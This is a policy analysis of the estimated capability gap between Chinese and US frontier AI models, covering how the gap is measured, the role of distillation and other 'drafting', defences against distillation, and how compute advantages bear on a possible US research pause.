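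scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The same analysis separates two questions that the word "gap" tends to blur. Looking backward, one asks when the leader was as good as the follower is now. Looking forward, one asks when the follower will be as good as the leader is now. Nearly all published figures look backward, because the forward version is a forecast. But a developer thinking about a pause needs the forward version.

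The gap can look very different measured backward than measured forward. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, looking backward. Anthropic had already announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. If the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would match Mythos around March 7, 2027, 11 months after that announcement. The uncertainty range is roughly nine to 14 months, and Mythos's score is itself an estimate.

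### The main estimates

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The seven-month average covers several years and appears to rest on models released before 2026, though people quote it as a current figure. For open-weight models alone, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

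The US government does its own testing, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 16 sets of tests and 35 models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

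Two months later, Zhipu did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the company's June model matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Cybersecurity has had the most attention because an open-weight model that can break into computers stays available for good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from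 long attacks on simulated networks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model may stall from losing track of its plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the program, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

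By October, the estimated gap in cybersecurity was at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber scale, six to seven months behind. Amodei estimated in May, according to Axios, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That seemed to overstate China's lag when Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later, but Epoch AI's result falls within Amodei's range, and K3's failure to take control of the browser software is also consistent with his estimate.

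### Why the estimates differ

**Public and private tests.** DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, but CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. On public mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that the public can't see. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

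The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be larger on private tests because developers train towards tests they know, or because public test questions end up in the training data. The private tests may also happen to cover skills these models are worse at. Either way, the private results are the better guide to how a model will do on work nobody prepared it for, which is what matters for AGI.

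Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which scaling01 translates into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, a third or less of its lag on the ECI. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the index, and K3 is good at both. According to Axios, it also beat the best American models at building the visible part of websites. The index is a reasonable guide for a business choosing a model, but it is less useful for judging whether Moonshot would overtake Anthropic during a pause, because it gives little weight to hard mathematics and hacking, where K3 is weak.

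**Changes of method.** In October, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points and Claude Fable 5.1 53. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi had 47 points and the new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Some of that 18-point gap is real, since Anthropic had released a better model. But the unchanged Kimi model lost points because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, among other things by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. Comparing the October and November rankings directly therefore exaggerates how far Kimi fell behind. This is why Raschka used a separate scale meant for comparisons over time.

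The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 3% behind US models in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares scores on a single test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a 3% gap can represent many months of progress.

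Even on a scale without a ceiling, a lag measured in months can suggest a different distance from a gap measured in points. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026, with a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual speed. The lag was only four months because American models had recently improved faster than usual.

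**Open-weight and Chinese models.** People often quote estimates for open-weight models as estimates for China. The two groups overlap heavily because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, and some open-weight models are American. By Raschka's count, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on December 1, which puts it about three months behind China's best open-weight model.

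**Unreleased models.** All these methods date a model from its public release, although its developer may have been using it for months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, only on June 9. A writer in ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them, and so adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven. The two months are a personal estimate, but adding some time is surely right. The delay before release also matters for a pause in training, because a developer that stopped training could still release models it had already built.

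The choice of estimate makes a large practical difference. If all the American companies paused for four months, they would lose all of a three-month lead but keep five months of a nine-month one. The longer estimates seem more relevant to me for deciding whether to pause, because they take in unreleased models and unfamiliar tests, but they also involve the most guesswork.

### The trend since January 2025

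DeepSeek was already catching up before R1. SemiAnalysis estimates that its V3 model roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. R1 followed within weeks and cut the lag to four months or less. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then. It soon grew again, at least in cybersecurity, where AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025.

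The table gives the measured lag of the main Chinese releases since R1.

| Model | Release | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Raschka | General | 130 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
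| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Raschka | General | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Raschka | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by December 3 |

Kimi K3 caused the biggest stir since R1. Axios wrote that it had nearly erased the American lead, but people who follow these models closely thought a larger gap remained. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5, while thezvi's *On Kimi K3* puts it at four months or more, with a best guess of six. K3 fell from third in the rankings in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released stronger models.

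The gap narrowed in most of these series up to the autumn of 2026. Raschka's lags at release fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64, and CAISI's fell from eight months to six. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Since then the gap has shown signs of widening. Claude Fable 5.2 has moved the frontier well beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models' outputs. One strong release from Moonshot or DeepSeek could overturn that prediction. Over the whole period the gap has fluctuated without closing, and the changes are no larger than the differences between the estimates.

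Forecasts of whether and when China will catch up depend heavily on how capability is measured. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models. Mozilla used data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and got a catch-up date of late 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese and American trend lines never meet.

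A six-month lag also means a larger gap in ability than it did in 2023, because frontier models are improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

### Developers outside the United States and China

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in November 2025, at 154.

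France's Mistral was much further behind. Its Mistral Medium 3, released on May 7, 2025, scores 134.9 on the ECI. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level almost eight months earlier and DeepSeek-R1 more than three months earlier, so Mistral was behind Chinese developers as well as American ones. The score is very uncertain. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Mistral's model would be no better than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, a lag of about 26 months. Mistral has released newer models since, so these figures describe only its position in 2025.

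South Korea wants its national models to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. This target is a gap in scores, which doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. In September 2026, DeepSeek's score on LiveBench was 97% of Anthropic's, while broader tests still showed Chinese models several months behind. A Korean model could meet the target on a test like LiveBench and still be half a year or more behind the frontier.

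## How followers keep up with the leader

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier with a small fraction of the compute, partly through their own research and partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. ChinaTalk calls this second advantage drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind a leader, out of the wind. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets most of the attention, but a follower can also learn from papers, suppliers, new employees and spies.

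The more a follower depends on drafting, the more a pause by the leader would slow it down too.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, stores the outputs, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model is usually called the teacher and the other the student. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that many developers do this legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model to build a rival to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regard this as a breach of their terms of service. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes it as a contractual violation.

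Distillation saves followers the most compute on the skills that took the leader the most compute to develop. Models now learn to reason and to carry out long tasks largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes a lot of compute because many attempts fail. American developers spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. A student model trained on the leader's successful attempts can skip much of this trial and error. That is why *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) identifies a model's step-by-step reasoning as the most valuable thing to collect.

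Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways Chinese companies used Claude's outputs to train their own models. Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into worked examples for its Qwen models to imitate. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers, write practice tasks and clean up reasoning that Zhipu had collected earlier. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild programming environments from records of its own customers' sessions. Zhipu and Xiaomi were getting help with their own reinforcement learning as well as answers to copy.

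In experiments, distillation can produce large gains. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to a July 2026 study cited by the Hindustan Times. Both models were DeepSeek's, so the result shows the technique's effect but not what DeepSeek took from American companies. It also covers only mathematics, where distillation seems to work unusually well.

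Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines experiments that trained Qwen models of different sizes on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a method called distillation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distillation cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on one mathematics test, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, but less than tenfold.

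The small students' results also show why distillation can't replace compute. A follower with few chips has to train smaller models, which learn less from the teacher. Epoch AI adds that a model that has to reason well in many settings will probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### How much the Chinese companies collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In its September report, Anthropic said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million exchanges in five months.

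| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. The other figures are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek collected more than three times as much per day.

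Not every exchange with Claude became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. The counts and attributions also come from Anthropic, which has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

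Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, and the company replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. That is a reasonable answer about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out training on older Claude models, which were the main target of the campaigns described in Anthropic's report.

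The Chinese government defends distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and traced how the practice spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, as The Straits Times reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. When US officials complained about distillation at a meeting in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard AI development technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. On August 1 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's official theory magazine, called distillation a legitimate practice that helps keep AI open to the whole world, according to AI Under Heaven.

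The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, and it isn't illegal. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a growing number of US companies that customise or distil Chinese models. The main difference is permission, since Chinese companies publish most of their best models for others to build on, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

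### Published research and proven methods

A follower can adopt many of the leader's ideas without repeating the research. Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI developed the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Other developers learned from their papers, or just from the news that something had worked. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers had their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

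Knowing that something is possible can also change what a company tries to build. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

Followers save compute mostly by avoiding failed experiments. AI developers use more compute for experiments than for the final training runs that produce their models, so a company that knew in advance what worked would need much less. In practice, followers can skip only some of the experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, which suggests that they still have a lot to find out for themselves. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would continue to advance during that time.

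MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the data. At those rates, matching what the leader could do seven months ago takes between a fifth and an eleventh of the compute the leader needed. At the higher rate, the seven-month delay would offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But the estimate covers reductions in compute from all causes, including better data and presumably distillation, so the effects of those can't be added to it.

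Chinese developers have useful ideas of their own. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 about DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs. Zhipu has adopted it. Moonshot has published a different design that handles texts of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) much more efficiently. American companies can read this research too, and they have more compute to test the ideas. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas helps followers enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

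### Training data and practice environments

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on sets of automatically scored tasks, which developers call environments. For example, the model might have to fix a faulty program so that it passes a series of tests. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest environments and specialised data, but ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely, and far more cheaply, some months later. In its example, a company that waits a few months gets the same training as an otherwise identical company for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

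The one-tenth price is illustrative, and the real saving is unknown but could be substantial. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. China's own industry for this kind of training material is at a very early stage, according to Qian, a researcher at GovAI, so Chinese developers still buy it. If the leaders stopped ordering new environments during a pause, followers would soon run out of new ones to buy at a discount.

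### Staff who move

Researchers know things that never get into papers, such as which promising methods failed. A researcher who changes employers can save the new employer months of experiments. Researchers constantly move between American companies, and ideas also spread through friends and, as ChinaTalk notes, house parties in San Francisco. This probably helps American companies keep up with one another more than it helps Chinese companies keep up with them.

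Few Chinese-origin AI researchers leave the United States. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to Qian. Prominent exceptions include Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Chinese companies offer less compute for experiments and pay roughly an eighth as much as US companies. Epoch AI, which looked only at early-career researchers and adjusted for the cost of living, finds a smaller pay gap, with OpenAI and Anthropic paying about twice as much as DeepSeek.

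More than half of DeepSeek's researchers trained only at Chinese universities, according to Contrary Research's *AI Progress the Battlefield of Cold War 2.0*, so it is hard to credit the company's success mainly to people trained in America. Qian concludes that researchers moving between developers would not matter much during a pause. The DeepSeek figure supports this for ordinary staff, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge one well-informed person might bring.

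### Theft

Stealing a model's weights, the parameters it has learned, would save a follower far more than any other way of drawing on the leader's work. The thief would have the leader's model and would only need enough chips to run it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that AI companies can't currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing weights. They worry most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to train successors.

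There is no good estimate of how much theft has helped followers so far. Unlike distillation, theft can happen before a model is released. A cautious leader that kept a dangerous model private for a year would protect it from distillation but would have to guard it against theft throughout.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over Chinese developers by about 6.5 months. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months before accounting for distillation.

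The figures fit a rule that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each is worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation, at 6.5 months, is then worth two doublings, or four times the compute. 80,000 Hours likewise says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, and this agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving.

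Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, which is close to the measured gap of about seven, but this match is weaker support than it appears. The evidence about distillation is scarce and includes experiments with DeepSeek-R1 similar to those Epoch AI used. Also, adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would make the real lead about nine months. If compute alone accounts for a 13-month gap, that leaves only four months for distillation and every other kind of drafting.

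Fist and colleagues, writing for the same institute in August, give different figures: a compute advantage of about tenfold and a lead of about eight months. They cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months, which would bring the lead to about 15. Under the rule above, however, a tenfold advantage should be worth less than 11 months. Saif Khan, one of the report's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate isn't independent support, because the think tank he runs is affiliated with the institute, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

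Estimates of the contribution of distillation, or of drafting as a whole, range from four to seven months. ChinaTalk estimates the total at somewhat more than 6.5 months because cheaper data, theft and borrowed ideas also contribute. Even four months would account for a large part of how close China now is to the frontier. None of the estimates implies that Chinese progress would stop without American models.

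### When a leader holds its models back

Drafting changes what happens when a leader delays its releases. Suppose company A releases each model as soon as it is ready, and company C, abroad, is seven months behind. In January, A decides to test every new model for six months before releasing it. A keeps developing models at the same speed, so only their release is delayed.

A releases nothing new until July. C keeps improving with the help of the models A has already released, and by July C's best model is only one month behind A's best public one. But A's best private model is six months ahead of its public one, so the true gap is still seven months, even though people would say that C had nearly caught up.

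After that, the best models C can access are six months old, and much depends on how badly it needs newer ones to learn from.

| Situation | Public gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| Delay, and C loses no ground | 1 month | 7 months |
| Delay, and C loses three months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Delay, and C loses six months | 7 months | 13 months |

In the last row, C is as far behind as the Institute for Progress would expect if C couldn't distil at all. C probably wouldn't fall that far behind, because it could still distil from six-month-old models, which would be better than its own. ChinaTalk expects this kind of delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

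The conclusion depends on C not making important discoveries of its own. If it does, it can overtake A's public models, take A's customers and use the income to buy compute. The true gap would then shrink below seven months, and A would be under pressure to cut its tests short. Chinese work on efficiency shows that followers can innovate. But so far, most of the ideas that advanced the frontier have come from companies with a lot of compute, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to find new ideas faster.

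A delay by one company does little to slow followers if its rivals keep releasing models that are just as good. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills. According to Anthropic, it gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it judged to have weaker safeguards. A follower could do the same if only one leading company held its models back. For a delay to work, the leading companies would have to delay together and keep their private models from leaking through spies or departing staff.

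There is a little evidence that keeping a model from the public helps prevent distillation. Anthropic has detected no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are available only to selected users, though it may have missed some.

### Defences against distillation

By late 2026, American companies had made distillation harder without withholding their models. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. They have also shared information about such attempts with Google through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University summarises.

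Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The Hindustan Times writes that Anthropic's measures might cost it about 5 to 7% of its revenue. That would be roughly $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year, based on the $65 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the middle of the year.

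Even a 90% reduction would leave many exchanges. Applied to the roughly 190 million in the September report, it would leave 19 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99% reduction would leave about 1.9 million, still more than twice the 800,000 examples in the DeepSeek experiment. An exchange isn't the same as a finished training example, and matching a frontier model takes far more than 800,000 examples, but the comparison suggests that the difference between 90% and 99% matters a lot.

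Hiding a model's reasoning also gives less protection in programming, according to ChinaTalk. It works best when the reasoning is most of what a follower needs, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. In programming, the customer still sees the finished code and the steps the model took, and a follower can run the code to check that it works. Several of the Chinese campaigns mainly targeted programming. It is the skill a developer most needs for automating its own research, so the defences may be weakest for the skill a leader would most want to protect. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards.

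Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling with the tighter defences. If the Institute for Progress is right, effective defences should add several months to the gap over the next year or so. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show how much distillation had helped.

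### ByteDance's ban

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese developer ByteDance, banned its Seed division from distilling any models but the company's own. AI Under Heaven and the Hindustan Times both report his reasons as paraphrased by the Chinese news site LatePost. Zhang argued that distillation essentially copies what Claude can already do, so it could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind because it did not distill other developers' models.

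Zhang's reasons may not have been purely technical, since The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The ban also changed less than it appears to, because ByteDance had prohibited distilling closed models since 2023, after earlier using OpenAI's. But his technical argument has merit. A student model has less to learn from its teacher as it catches up, and once it has caught up, its developer has to explore independently, with the researchers, compute and experience it has built up. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had a similar worry in 2024, when he said that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating.

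Most Chinese companies can't afford ByteDance's choice. They have few chips and many competitors, and a start-up without ByteDance's advertising income may run out of money before it makes discoveries of its own. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast".

Epoch AI argues that copying can help a follower, because a company close to the frontier has a better chance of passing it with a discovery of its own. A follower could therefore sensibly start with distillation and later switch to its own research. Some researchers at Chinese companies doubt that the switch would be easy. They told the Hindustan Times that recursive self-improvement, if it comes, may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have built.

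American attempts to stop distillation push the other Chinese companies towards ByteDance's position. They may fall further behind at first, which would give a cautious leader more time. But those that survive would depend less on American models, so a later American pause would slow them less.

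## What computing power does to a lead

A Chinese developer that can learn less from American models has to do more of its own research, and for that it needs chips. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, run them at scale and do the experiments that lead to better methods. Compute for training limits how large a model can be and how long it can be trained. With more compute for experiments, researchers can try more ideas at once. Compute for running models limits how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters more as the copies take over jobs from people, including AI research.

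Two countries with equally good models can have very unequal power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep its real advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones. Chinese models didn't quite catch up, but the distinction between model quality and power still holds. A company that can run a million copies of a model will get more done than one that can run a hundred thousand.

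### What the ratios count

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3.5:1 to 50:1, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the leading developers in each country. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives one ratio for the two countries and another for a single pair of companies. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a lower figure for the countries without explaining how it was reached.

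| US advantage | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |
| 16 to 1 | Leading US developers and Chinese developers, including compute the Chinese rent abroad | ChinaTalk |
| 10 to 1 | All compute in each country, late 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country, late 2026 | Parrack |
| 7 to 1 | Compute capacity of each country | The Freedom Frequency |
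| 3.5 to 1 | One leading US developer and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

China's share of the world's compute is much larger than its share of compute production because it buys, rents and smuggles American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. If China had only the remaining third, a 9-to-1 compute disadvantage would become 27 to 1.

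The ratios of 16 between developers and 9 between countries can both be right if the leading American developers hold a share of their country's compute nearly twice as large as the share Chinese developers hold of China's. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between two companies is harder to reconcile with them. If five American developers had 16 times as much compute as seven Chinese ones, the average American developer would have 22 times as much as the average Chinese one. Parrack's pair must be much closer in compute than average, perhaps because the Chinese company is one of the largest. For most other pairs, a calculation that starts from 3.5 will understate the American advantage.

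All these ratios are based on computing power, not the number of chips. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has argued that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and could simply link more of them together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that "mainstream" includes the chips in washing machines and car engines, which are useless for training a frontier model. It estimated in April 2026 that China's AI compute equalled that of 2.5 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip used as a common unit.

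### From compute to research speed

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, concludes that the United States could run frontier research below full speed without falling behind while it continued to deploy AI, mainly because of its compute advantage. Having 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart may make research roughly 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research is hard to divide up, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

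If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute (the exponent is ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51). A US developer could then match its rival's speed with 29% of its own compute and move the other 71% to safety work. That split doesn't depend on the square root, because equal compute gives equal speed under any such rule. The square root does affect how fast the developer's research would be if it moved a smaller or larger share.

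| Share of research compute moved to safety | Research compute left, compared with the rival's | Research speed compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 43% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 71% | Equal | Equal |
| 80% | 0.7 times | 0.84 times |
| 90% | 0.35 times | 0.59 times |

Parrack suggests that a developer use twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival does, which would free 43% of the developer's compute and still let its lead grow. A developer that moved 80% of its compute away from research would lose only about two months of its lead each year, so a seven-month lead would last three and a half years. If it stopped research completely, the same lead would be gone in seven months.

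These results are probably too optimistic. At 1.9 times the speed, American developers' lead over Chinese ones should have grown by about ten months every year, yet the measured gap has fluctuated around seven months. Distillation could explain this. If it is worth four times as much compute, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, it would more than cancel a 3.5 to 1 advantage. A US developer that cut its research compute to its rival's level would then lose ground, because the rival would still have the help of American models. It would lose ground more slowly as its own progress slowed and left less to copy. The 71% is therefore an upper limit for a developer whose models others can still distil.

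The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute adds about three and a quarter months of lead, which gives a different result. On that estimate, moving 71% of a developer's research compute to safety would shorten its lead by about six months, but only once. ChinaTalk similarly reasons that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

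How extra compute affects a lead depends on whether it gives a developer a fixed head start or a permanently faster rate of progress. The gap has been stable in recent years, which looks more like a fixed head start. But Parrack's version, in which progress is permanently faster, may describe the future better, because AI models are doing more and more of the research and a developer with more compute can run more of them.

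### Pooling, mistakes and theft

China might pool its companies' compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. That project would be a far stronger rival than the one in the 3.5 to 1 comparison, but it would still have less compute than any of the largest American companies. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

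Pooling Chinese companies' compute would also be difficult. ChinaTalk points to the fierce competition between them. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab's efforts to arrange partnerships and pool resources for training models, but doubts that state direction will fit easily with market-led innovation. Some of the compute is in other countries, and the chips come from different makers, so the government couldn't easily combine it all into one large machine.

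A developer could also lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lead range from five weeks to a year, and a developer that relied on too high an estimate might move too much compute to safety and not notice until it had fallen behind. It would still own the chips, so it could move all that compute back to research. If it was three months behind by then, it would catch up in about three and a half months at 1.9 times its rival's speed.

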